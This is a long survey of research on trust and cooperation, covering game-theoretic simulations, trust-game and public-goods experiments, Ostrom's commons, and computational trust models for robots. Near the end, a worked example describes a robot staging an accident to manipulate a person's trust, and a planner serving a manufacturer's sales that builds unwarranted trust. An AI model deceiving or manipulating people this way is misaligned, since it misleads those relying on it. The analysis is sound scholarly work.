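Errors made trust more valuable, because TUC overlooks many of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when agents made errors in 2 to 3 per cent of their moves. They also raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt when agents made errors. When Perret and colleagues increased trust by lowering the probability of later checks from 25 to 4 per cent, cooperation rose in the Stag Hunt but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

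These simulations show which of five strategies survive when agents copy successful agents in this way. They are good evidence that occasional checking can protect trust from an exploiter, but they don't show that people or machines follow TUC, or that the surviving strategies maximise expected utility. An agent using TUC counts its partner's moves and follows a fixed rule, without estimating probabilities or comparing utilities. The results also depend on the modeller's choice of strategies. For example, an agent using TUC never trusts again after catching a defection, and Perret and colleagues chose the threshold and the checking rate instead of letting them evolve.

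### Users and developers of AI systems

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to people who use AI systems and the companies that develop them. Developers make either safe or unsafe systems. Users can adopt a system every time, never adopt it, or play Tit-for-Tat, checking every round and dropping the system if it proves unsafe. They can also use a version of TUC, or a distrustful strategy that checks less often after several unsafe results in a row. This last strategy avoids TUC's wasteful checks on a known defector in every round.

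In the main example, the developer gains 4 from each round of use. The user gains 4 if the system is safe and loses 0.8 if it is unsafe. Making the system safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5 a round, and a developer whose unsafe system is in use incurs a penalty v.

If every user adopts without checking, a developer earns 3.5 a round from a safe system and 4 − v from an unsafe one, where v is the penalty, so the safe system earns more only if v is above 0.5. Over ten rounds with a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe system earns 39 from a user who never checks but only 3.9 from one who checks and drops it after the first round. A safe system earns 35 from either. If everyone adopts at first, the safe system therefore earns more on average when more than about 11 per cent of users check.

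Checking on developers is a public good, so each user would rather leave the cost to others. With a penalty of 0.1, developers stayed safe when the monitoring cost was low. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, the population cycled as users checked less, developers began to act unsafely and users started checking more again. At a cost of 1, users eventually stopped adopting the technology and developers stayed unsafe.

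Bashir and colleagues also simulated agents that learn from their own results instead of copying others. Safe development then persisted at higher monitoring costs, partly because agents kept trying strategies at random, so some users were always checking. When agents did this 10 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a monitoring cost of 2, but safety collapsed when they did it 1 per cent of the time.

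The equations of Bashir and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that regulation alone is not enough. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, an outcome in which all systems are safe and everyone adopts them is stable even when nobody checks, because the model penalises every unsafe system in use. However, an outcome in which all systems are unsafe and nobody adopts them is also stable. A developer without customers saves money by neglecting safety, and a user who tries an unsafe system is worse off. Penalties can therefore preserve justified trust but cannot create it.

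### Inferring what a partner values

Tit-for-Tat and TUC react to what a partner did, without asking why. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that tries to work out what its partner wants. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. With one partner, its utility is

U = own payoff + b × partner's payoff,

where b is the probability it gives to the partner having the same kind of utility function. It cares about the partner as much as about itself if it is sure that the partner is another Reciprocator, and not at all if it is sure that the partner isn't.

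Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator and can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He gives if 3b > 1, or b > 1/3, where b is the probability he assigns to Alice being a Reciprocator. If she is not one, he thinks she is equally likely to be selfish or an altruist who always values others as much as herself. He starts with b = 1/2, so he gives. If Alice moves first and gives, b rises to about 2/3, since a Reciprocator or an altruist would have given and a selfish player would not. If she keeps her money, b falls to about 2 per cent, assuming players act at random 2.5 per cent of the time, and Bob gives nothing.

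Bob also takes into account what Alice had reason to think of him. If he has just refused to give, her refusal might be justified retaliation, so he doesn't conclude that she is selfish. He can forgive more as he learns more, because one bad move from a partner with a long good record is probably an accident.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in populations of ten, in games whose payoffs and available actions changed every time. It became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. It also succeeded when partners met only once, if enough of the others could watch. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it did better than Tit-for-Tat, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and extortioners in nearly every setting, and sustained cooperation at error rates two to three times as high as those strategies could.

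The Reciprocator maximises expected utility, but not only its own reward. The simulations selected agents for their own payoffs, yet the winners also valued their partners' payoffs. This is consistent with Alger and Weibull's result that evolution favours selfishness when preferences are private and people meet at random. Their players know nothing about each other's past, whereas a Reciprocator can learn from a partner's behaviour. When players met only once and few others could watch, selfish agents won in the simulations too.

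Players can also use such inferences without valuing a partner's payoff. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, studied players who estimate how cooperative a partner is and respond to that estimate without maximising a utility. Players who were slightly less generous than their partners seemed to be could beat a wider range of strategies, but more generous players did better when cooperation was very valuable.

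The Reciprocator's task is easier in these simulations than it would be elsewhere, because it knows in advance which types of agent it might meet and the selfish ones are short-sighted. They choose the highest payoff in the current game and never cooperate to build a reputation. A selfish agent that planned ahead, like Row in the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, could behave like a Reciprocator until near the end and then defect. It would need to adopt the Reciprocator's behaviour only temporarily, even if, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue, nobody can fake that behaviour without adopting it.

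## Experiments with people and studies of real commons

In a simulation, the modeller decides what every agent wants, but people bring their own motives to an experiment, and the experimenter controls only the money. If participants don't maximise their own earnings, they may care about something besides money, or they may have misunderstood the game. Experimenters have spent decades trying to tell these explanations apart.

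### The investment game with real money

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) ran the first investment game with 32 pairs of strangers. Trustors and trustees sat in separate rooms, each with ten $1 bills. The experimenters tripled whatever a trustor sent to the trustee. Partners were anonymous, each pair played once, and even the experimenters could not find out who had sent what. These conditions ruled out reputation, contracts and fear of punishment as reasons to cooperate.

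*The Trust Game* (Futility Closet, 2021) recounts an experiment in which 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, although nobody would have done so if everyone had cared only about money. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, an average loss of 50 cents. The trustees returned about 30 per cent of what they received, slightly less than the third that a trustor needs to break even.

Berg and colleagues then showed these results to a new group before it played. The new trustors sent slightly more, $5.36 on average. Their trustees returned an average of $6.46, about 40 per cent of what they received, so trusting was now profitable on average. Amounts varied widely between pairs in both groups.

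Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many later experiments also found that trustors lost money on average. They write that if sending money were only an investment, people "would keep making bad investments". Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Trustors sent about half of their money on average, and trustees returned about 37 per cent of what they received, which is close to the share at which trustors break even when the experimenter triples the money.

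Some details of the procedure mattered. Trustors sent less when their partner was simulated, or when the experimenter paid only randomly chosen players or decisions. Trustees returned less if they were students or had also played as trustors. But *Trust games* found no significant effect of hiding people's choices from the experimenter, which suggests that people weren't sending money just to make a good impression.

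Most of these experiments used students. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, had 7,236 people play a trust game, in nationally representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Trustors' expected returns helped to explain how much they sent, so self-interest was one of their motives. But a country's average transfer is a poor measure of how trustworthy its people think strangers are. *Trust and its determinants*, from an OECD project covering six countries, found that survey answers about trusting others came closer to measuring this belief, while behaviour in the experiments reflected willingness to cooperate.

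### Separating trust from generosity

A trustor who sends $5 may expect to make a profit, or may be happy for a stranger to receive $15. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) separated these motives by having different people play each of three games. The first was the ordinary investment game. In the second, trustees could not return anything, so any money sent was a gift. In the third, trustors made no choice, so trustees had no favour to repay. Both players started with the amounts that a pair in the first game had after the transfer, and the trustee could then give money to the trustor.

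| Game | Pairs | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Trustee cannot return money | 30 | $3.63 | – |
| Trustor makes no choice | 32 | – | $2.06 |

About three-fifths of the $5.97 that trustors sent can therefore be attributed to generosity, and only the remaining $2.34 to trust. Similarly, trustees gave $2.06 to a poorer partner who had done nothing for them, so at most $2.88 of what they returned was repayment for the trustor's kindness.

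Cox's evidence for repayment was weaker than his evidence for trust, because one of his three statistical tests found no significant difference between the returns in the two games. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with Americans recruited outside universities. Trustors again sent less when trustees could not return any money. But trustees returned about as much when they had received the money automatically as when a trustor had chosen to send it. They may therefore have returned money because the trustor had less, as Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse players would, rather than because they felt they owed it.

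Each person played only one game, so the three games can split an average into parts but can't show which individuals trusted. The comparison also assumes that people have the same preferences in all three. A referee objected that the games might bring different norms of fairness to mind, and Cox left this question to later research. He also discussed the possibility that trustors send less when a trustee can betray them, because they expect betrayal to make them angry. If so, the $2.34 underestimates how much they trusted.

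### Is betrayal worse than bad luck?

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested for such a dislike of betrayal using the trust game with payoffs of $10, $15, $8 and $22. They asked trustors for the lowest probability of trust being honoured at which they would take the risk, rather than whether they trusted. A trustor who cares only about average earnings should answer 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

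Other participants answered the same question about a lottery with the same payoffs. On average, they required a 32 per cent chance of the good outcome when the draw also determined whether a second person received $15 or $22, and 37 per cent when there was no second person. Participants whose outcome depended on another person's decision required 54 per cent. Someone who cares only about their own earnings would give the same answer in all three cases, however much they dislike risk. Inequity aversion can't explain the gap between 32 and 54 per cent either, because each person's possible payoffs were the same in those two games.

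Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that being betrayed has a cost of its own. Suppose the trustor's utility is 1 for the good outcome, 0 for losing by chance, and −b for losing through betrayal. If the safe $10 has a utility of 0.32, as the lottery answers suggest, a trustor is indifferent at 54 per cent when

0.54 − 0.46b = 0.32,

which makes b about 0.48. Betrayal then adds almost half as much again to the gap between winning $15 and winning $8, as if the trustor had lost another $3 or so. In the experiment, 9 of the 31 trustees chose to honour trust. At 29 per cent, trusting them would have just about broken even, but a typical trustor wanted much better odds.

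In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) added five countries to the American results. In all six countries, people asked for better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on a lottery. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in Brazil to 25 in Oman, but it was not statistically significant in Brazil or China.

The gap therefore appears repeatedly with this method, but other explanations are possible. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) point out in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that the method assumes participants maximise expected utility. If they do, the odds they ask for depend only on how much they value the outcomes, not on their guess about the actual odds. But many people are uncomfortable with unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and green balls, and another holds them in an unknown mixture.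 People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No probability of drawing red from the second urn could justify this, because it would have to be below a half when red wins and above a half when green wins.

For people like this, a guess about how many strangers are trustworthy can affect the answer. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical player with fairly typical attitudes to uncertainty and no dislike of betrayal. This player asks for a 40 per cent chance from a trustee but 31 per cent from a lottery, only because the player has different expectations about the two. When Li and colleagues measured attitudes to unknown odds directly, they found no betrayal aversion. Participants were more comfortable with unknown odds that came from a person's choice than with those that came from a deck of cards, although they responded less to differences in how likely a trustee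 was to behave well.

Experiments that made the odds comparable have also mostly failed to find betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning, in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told participants that the chance of meeting a trustworthy partner was either 46 or 80 per cent. At 46 per cent, participants were more willing to trust a person than to enter a lottery with the same odds, and at 80 per cent there was no difference. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, also found people more willing to risk money on a stranger than on a lottery, in two studies with 841 participants. This may be because people feel uneasy about signalling distrust.

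However, *What you don't know won't hurt you* found substantial betrayal aversion with a design that varied how players learned the outcome. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) adapted that design and found betrayal aversion in one experiment but not in a second seven months later. A trustor who wants better odds from people than from lotteries may dislike betrayal, but the original experiment can't separate this from discomfort with unknown odds.

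### Does being trusted make people trustworthy?

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo tested for trust responsiveness by asking trustees to estimate how confident the trustors were, after giving them evidence of that confidence. Trustees who thought the trustor had more confidence in them were considerably more likely to honour trust. The experimenters also varied the payoffs to distinguish this motive from inequity aversion and from responses to the trustor's kindness or need. Kindness and need mattered too, but only in combination with the trustee's belief that the trustor was confident.

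Belief and behaviour could also be correlated because people who already intend to honour trust assume that everyone expects them to. Giving trustees some evidence before asking for their beliefs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they can interpret the evidence to fit their intentions. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, therefore told second movers exactly what their partners had said they expected. The correlation between these expectations and the second movers' generosity was then close to zero. This is considerable evidence against a strong general effect of expectations, although some people may still respond to being trusted. A trustor would be unwise to rely on its trust to make the trustee trustworthy.

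### Why giving declines

In a typical public goods experiment, people give around half of their tokens in the first round but very little by the tenth. Players who maximised only their own reward would give nothing in any round, so both the early giving and the decline need an explanation.

In *Why Free Ride?* (1988), James Andreoni tested whether giving falls because confused players gradually learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. He unexpectedly restarted the game after the last round, and giving jumped back up, which it should not have done if learning were the only cause.

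Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked players how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About half said they would give more if the others gave more, and nearly a third said they would give nothing, regardless of what the others did. The conditional cooperators mostly offered a little less than the others' average. This shortfall is enough to make giving collapse even without free riders. For example, if everyone gives 80 per cent of the previous round's average, contributions fall by almost nine-tenths in ten rounds.

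Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, found that many people also matched the contributions of computer players, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. Some apparent cooperation may therefore come from people who wrongly think that giving pays best when others give. Andreoni's result shows that learning can't explain the whole decline, but the findings with computer players mean that researchers can't safely treat every contribution as evidence of concern for others.

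### Punishing free riders

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that players can stop the decline if they can punish one another. They had 240 students play in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token given to the common project returned 0.4 to each member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. The groups changed after every round so that no two players met twice.

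In half of the rounds, players saw what the others had given and could then pay one token to take three from another member. A player who maximised only their own reward would never pay for this, since any improvement in a free rider's behaviour would benefit only strangers. Yet 84 per cent of the players punished at least once, and most of the punishment fell on people who had given less than average. Giving rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over those without it. In an earlier experiment where groups stayed together, giving came close to the maximum.

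As in Fehr and Schmidt's model, selfish players may contribute only because they fear punishment, so these results don't show that everyone who gave more had become generous. Own-reward utility could explain selfish players' contributions, but it cannot explain the behaviour of the players who punish.

Punishment also costs the group money. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short game, groups that could punish earned no more than groups that could not, because the cost of punishing cancelled out the benefit of greater cooperation. In the long game they earned more, because the threat of punishment was by then usually enough to keep people contributing.

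People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment in 16 cities. In every city, players punished some people who had contributed less than the punisher. In cities such as Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people found it acceptable to evade taxes or dodge fares. Average contributions in the game with punishment ranged from 5.7 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

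Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, likewise found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people trust each other more. Comparisons between countries can't establish that trust is the cause, since wealth, law and education differ too, but they count against the idea that punishment is a simple substitute for trust. For punishment to work, players have to expect others to punish the right people, and the people punished have to accept it as a reason to contribute. In a separate meta-analysis, Balliet and Van Lange concluded that trust matters for cooperation mainly when people's interests conflict.

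### Commons that lasted and commons that failed

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who, unlike students in a laboratory, could redraw the boundaries of their game or appoint an inspector. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water, in some cases for centuries.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, as in Hardin's example, privately owned cows grazed on a shared pasture in the Alps. But a regulation of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Each family's supply of hay therefore limited how many cows it could send, and outsiders had no right to graze cows there. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many and kept half of the money, so even an official who cared only about money had a reason to count the cows.

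Other communities made it easy for users to watch each other. On some canals around Valencia in Spain, farmers take water in turn, and the next farmer in line waits at the canal and will notice if the one before takes too long. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers draw lots for fishing sites each September, and every boat moves to the next site each day so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. Anyone who takes another boat's site is likely to meet the fisher whose turn it is. Monitoring takes little extra effort in both places because users are already there to take their own turn.

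Ostrom also described failures. In the bay of Bodrum, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, larger boats and newcomers joined the local fishers, and no group could limit the total catch. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers had a careful system for taking turns with their nets on the beach, but they could not stop people from adding nets. The turns were fair, but the extra nets used up the profit, as in Gordon's model. Rules for sharing a resource protect it only if someone can also limit how much people take or how many people take it.

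From these cases Ostrom drew eight design principles for lasting institutions:

- Clear boundaries define both the resource and the people who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or accountable to them.
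- Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
- Users have cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
- In larger systems, smaller organisations sit within larger ones.

Small first penalties make sense if people sometimes break rules by mistake or in an emergency. The offender learns that others are watching, and everyone else learns that cheating is noticed, without the penalty driving out someone who would otherwise cooperate. Ostrom thought that people commit to rules as long as they see most others keeping them. If so, monitoring protects the trust of those who comply as well as deterring those who might not.

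Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They found that the evidence broadly supported the principles, but recommended dividing three of them into separate parts, for example to distinguish a clear boundary around a forest from a clear list of its users. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, compared 69 cases and found that success depended on combinations of principles rather than on any single one. Both reviews rely mostly on case studies that researchers had not chosen at random. Successful communities may also find it easier to set up courts and pay guards, so the institutions may be partly a result of success.

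Experiments can test the causal claim on a small scale. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight draw on a shared resource in a laboratory. When players could fine each other but not talk, the cost of the fines used up most of the benefit. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt a system of fines earned about 90 per cent of the maximum after the cost of fines, and they rarely needed to fine anyone. Talking alone also helped a great deal, although players' promises were not binding.

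Ostrom's cases refute Hardin's claim that freedom in a commons must bring ruin to all, because even one commons that lasts for centuries is a counterexample. They do not show that most commons are safe, since Ostrom selected many of them because they had lasted. They also do not contradict the calculation for four herders who choose independently and without enforceable rules. Törbel's villagers changed that game by excluding outsiders, counting cows and fining offenders. Hardin later said that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons. His account still describes open fisheries reasonably well, but he was wrong to suppose that only private ownership or state control could prevent ruin.

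### Own reward or any utility?

Field evidence does not show what users of a commons want. A farmer in Valencia who closes his gate on time because a neighbour is watching may be a perfectly selfish player in a repeated game. The anonymous, one-shot experiments are much harder to reconcile with own-reward utility. The 19 people in Cox's experiment who gave money to a stranger who could not return it gained nothing by doing so, and neither did the people who punished others in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

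But this is evidence against a particular utility function, and Cox emphasises that it does not refute game theory. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether generous people maximise any utility function. They asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and another person several times, and varied how much a token was worth to each. If someone chooses division A when B is available, and elsewhere chooses B when A would leave money to spare, no sensible utility function fits both choices. About nine in ten students never contradicted themselves like this, although fewer than a quarter always kept everything. Most students behaved as if they were maximising a utility that gave some weight to the other person.

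Andreoni and Miller's students faced no uncertainty, so their consistency supports utility maximisation but does not test whether people weight utilities by probabilities. People who prefer the urn with known odds whichever colour wins violate expected utility theory, even if their utility function includes concern for others. Li and colleagues found that participants also departed from the theory when they judged how likely a trustee was to behave well. The broad claim that people maximise some expected utility is therefore not exactly true, but for reasons that have little to do with selfishness.

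A utility function can still include motives that depend on what others do. Cox models reciprocity by making a trustee's utility depend on how much the trustor sent, so the trustee gives more weight to the trustor's payoff after receiving a favour. To answer Binmore's objection about flexible theories, such a function must also predict what people do in a new game.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) applied this test to inequity aversion in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*. They estimated Fehr and Schmidt's two weights for each participant and then had the same people play other games, including a public goods game. The model predicted the group's behaviour quite well, but predicted each individual's behaviour much less accurately. A trustor who meets a random stranger needs only the group's average to estimate how likely the stranger is to honour trust. But someone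 choosing a particular business partner can't safely infer from that partner's fairness in one situation how trustworthy they will be in another.

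## Cognitive theories of trust as models for robots

A robot that relies on another agent to do part of its work has to judge that particular agent, as a person does when choosing a business partner. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have tried to describe how an artificial agent could make this judgement. Many break trust down into separate estimates that a program can store and update, such as how competent and how willing a partner is.

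### Marsh's formula

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) proposed what researchers usually consider the first computational model of trust. The model represents trust as a number from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including 1. Zero means no trust either way, as with a stranger. Marsh excludes 1 because it would be blind trust, and someone who trusts blindly no longer considers the other agent. Marsh's view is almost the opposite of Nguyen's, which treats trust as an unquestioning attitude.

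An agent starts from its general trust in a partner, T, which it estimates from their past dealings in similar situations. An optimist uses the highest past value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average. The agent then multiplies T by the utility of the task, U, and by its importance, I:

situational trust = U × I × T.

It compares the result with a threshold, which rises with the perceived risk, R, and falls with the partner's perceived competence, C:

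cooperation threshold = I × R/(C + T).

The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold.

In Marsh's example, two agents, Y and Z, each have a piece of furniture that is too heavy to move alone. Y has often worked with Z and sets U = 0.8, I = 0.5, T = 0.63, R = 0.4 and C = 0.7. Its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252 and its threshold is 0.5 × 0.4/1.33 = 0.150, so it accepts Z's help. In a second version, Y trusts Z less (T = 0.25) and the job is more important (I = 0.85). With R = 0.3 and C = 0.8, situational trust is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.243, so Y would rather not cooperate. If Y has to move the furniture anyway, Marsh suggests a safety net, such as alternating between the two pieces and carrying each a short way at a time, so that neither agent has much to lose.

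Marsh included importance because utility alone seemed too narrow a basis for a decision. But importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. As long as I and C + T are positive, the rule is simply to cooperate if

U × T × (C + T) > R.

The left-hand side is 0.67 in the first version, above 0.4, and 0.21 in the second, below 0.3. Y refuses in the second version mainly because it trusts Z less, and would also refuse if the job hardly mattered. For jobs that have to get done, Marsh also considers dividing by importance in the threshold. Importance then does affect the decision, and greater importance makes cooperation more likely.

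Negative values cause worse problems. Suppose Y distrusts Z (T = −0.7) and thinks it barely competent (C = 0.2), with U = 0.8, R = 0.5 and I = 1. Situational trust is −0.56, which is above the threshold of 0.5/(−0.5) = −1, so under the rule Y should cooperate with Z despite both judgements. Marsh noticed this problem and considered removing T from the threshold again, which would fix this case.

Marsh describes the trust values as subjective probabilities, but they can be negative, so they aren't probabilities. A robot that knows the probability of success, the possible loss and the possible gain would do better to use Coleman's formula. When a robot doesn't know that probability, Marsh's model is more useful as a list of what to keep track of, including how competent the partner was in similar tasks and whether it returned earlier favours.

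### The beliefs behind delegation

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) define trust as a set of beliefs that supports delegating a task, and object to treating it as a single unexplained number. The trustor has a goal, and believes that the trustee can do what the goal requires and will do it. The trustor also believes that it depends on the trustee, either because it can't reach the goal alone or because relying on the trustee is better. If the trustee has intentions of its own, the trustor must also believe that it intends to do the task, won't change its mind and is confident that it can succeed.

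Their formula for the degree of trust multiplies the strengths of four beliefs, each between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence.

Opportunity covers circumstances outside the trustee, such as whether the doorway is wide enough for the furniture. Suppose that Y can ask either of two helpers:

| Helper | Opportunity | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
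|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hearted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Clumsy | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.58 |

Both helpers are equally likely to get Y's furniture to the door, but Y should prepare for them differently. The half-hearted helper may leave once its own furniture is out, so Y should insist on moving Y's piece first. If that makes the helper certain to stay, the degree of trust rises to 0.73. Changing the order would not help the clumsy helper, which needs practice or a lighter load. Marsh's model could record a lower competence for the clumsy helper and a lower general trust for the half-hearted one. But low general trust could also reflect ill will or bad luck, and Marsh's formula doesn't distinguish among these causes.

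Castelfranchi and Falcone give the example of a father who worries about a boy walking his daughter home. He would ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than for the probability that the boy will assault her, because he needs something on which to base an estimate. They agree with Williamson that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only a subjective probability, but they think he overlooked the beliefs that produce the probability, which also indicate how to change it.

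This is a good argument against storing one number for each partner, but not against maximising expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser needs a probability of success for each possible action, such as asking the clumsy helper to carry a wardrobe or a chair. Separate beliefs about ability and persistence let a robot work out these probabilities even for arrangements it has never tried.

The multiplication also assumes that the four beliefs are independent. Suppose half of all helpers are both able and willing, and the other half are neither. A trustor that assigns 0.5 each to ability and willingness, and is certain of everything else, calculates a degree of trust of 0.25, although half of the helpers would succeed.

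Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory conflicts with expected-utility maximisation in one part, which lets an agent set a limit on acceptable damage and refuse any delegation that could exceed it, however unlikely the damage and however large the benefit. Such an agent violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no odds of success against unacceptable damage would make it indifferent between delegating and not delegating. A designer might still want the limit in a robot that handles dangerous chemicals, since the robot's estimates of very small probabilities may be badly wrong.

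*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* also rejects the idea that trust exists only when the trustee is tempted to betray it. Partners who share a goal still rely on each other, and being trusted can give someone a reason to do well. *Principles of Trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) starts with reliance on tools and works up to trust based on morality and reputation. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) applies these ideas to populations of people and machines by mapping who depends on whom and whom each agent believes to be trustworthy.

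### Recognising a situation that calls for trust

Wagner and Arkin (2011) did not begin with a model of trust. They gave a robot an outcome matrix, which lists the rewards that the robot and a person get from each combination of their actions. The robot can then check the matrix to find out whether the situation calls for trust at all. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, restate Wagner's conditions as follows:

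- The trustee does not act before the trustor.
- If the trustor trusts, its reward depends substantially on what the trustee does.
- If the trustor does not trust, its reward hardly depends on the trustee.
- The trustor does best if it trusts and the trustee honours that trust, and worst if it trusts and the trustee does not.
- The trustor thinks the trustee is likely enough to honour trust.

The designer has to decide what counts as "substantially" and "hardly". Unlike the other conditions, the last one concerns whether to trust rather than whether the situation calls for trust.

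Kreps's trust game passes the tests on the trustor's rewards. The trustor gets $10 or −$5 for trusting, depending on the trustee, and $0 for staying out, whatever the trustee does. The Stag Hunt also passes, because hunting the stag yields 4 or 0, depending on the partner, while hunting the hare always yields 3. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails because a prisoner who testifies gets 0 or −3, depending on the partner, and because testifying against a silent partner is better for the prisoner than mutual silence.

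None of the conditions involves the trustee's rewards. A robot that guides people out of a building can therefore be a trustee even if it could never gain by misleading them, since it may still break down or get lost. People's judgements of whether a situation required trust correlated only moderately with the conditions, at 0.59 for written stories and 0.41 for mazes. A robot would also have to fill in the matrix itself, which means estimating what a person wants before it can determine whether that person needs to trust it.

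### Planning around a person's trust

A robot can also take account of how its actions will affect people's trust in it. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that clears a table while a person watches and may step in. The robot can't observe the person's trust directly, so it estimates that trust from whether they step in, and plans its actions to maximise the team's total reward. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, with trust as a hidden variable.

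Suppose a robot has to clear a plastic bottle and a wine glass. It earns 1 for the bottle and 3 for the glass, but nothing for an item if the person steps in. People always let it take the bottle. Those with high trust let it take the glass 80 per cent of the time and those with low trust 20 per cent. The robot initially assigns equal probability to high and low trust, so the probability that the person will let it take the glass is 0.5. Starting with the glass therefore gives an expected total of 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5. Now suppose that moving the bottle successfully raises the probability of high trust to 0.8. The person will then let the robot take the glass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so starting with the bottle gives an expected total of 1 + 0.68 × 3 = 3.04. A robot that maximised only its next reward would start with the glass, because the expected reward is 1.5 for the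 glass and 1 for the bottle.

Chen and colleagues tested their model with 201 people in an online simulation and 20 people working with a real robot. Teams performed better when the robot took the person's trust into account in its planning. The researchers also concluded that maximising trust for its own sake might not improve performance, since a person who trusts a robot too much will let it attempt things it can't do.

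The same reasoning can lead a robot to deceive. Suppose the robot always breaks glasses, losing 9 each time, and must reach for the glass unless the person stops it. If it moves the bottle well first, the person lets it take the glass 68 per cent of the time, and its expected total is 1 − 0.68 × 9 = −5.12. If dropping the bottle on purpose lowers the probability of high trust to 0.1, the person lets it take the glass only 26 per cent of the time, and the expected total rises to −2.34. The staged accident brings the person's trust closer to the warranted level, but by misleading them. A robot that could warn the person about the glass would do better still, so the designer should include a warning among its options.

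A robot that moves the bottle first and then handles the glass safely has earned some of the trust it gains. But it also manages that trust, because it chose the bottle partly for its effect on the person, and skill with bottles is weak evidence of skill with glasses. The robot's utility function protects the person. Chen and colleagues' robot maximises the team's reward, so it gains nothing when the person lets it break a glass. If a manufacturer replaced the team's reward with its own sales, the same planner would build trust whether or not the robot deserved it, much as the selfish Row imitates Tit-for-Tat until it benefits more from stopping. Razin and Feigh suggest a better use for such models: a robot could estimate whether someone trusts it too much or too little, and tell them.

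### Following a robot in an emergency

Robinette, Wagner and Howard applied outcome matrices to evacuations. They represented each factor in an evacuee's decision to follow a robot as a matrix, combined the matrices in a weighted sum, and proposed using internet surveys to set the weights. A trial then showed how hard such decisions are to predict. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and guided half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot directed people to an exit they had not used before, although they could have left the way they came in.

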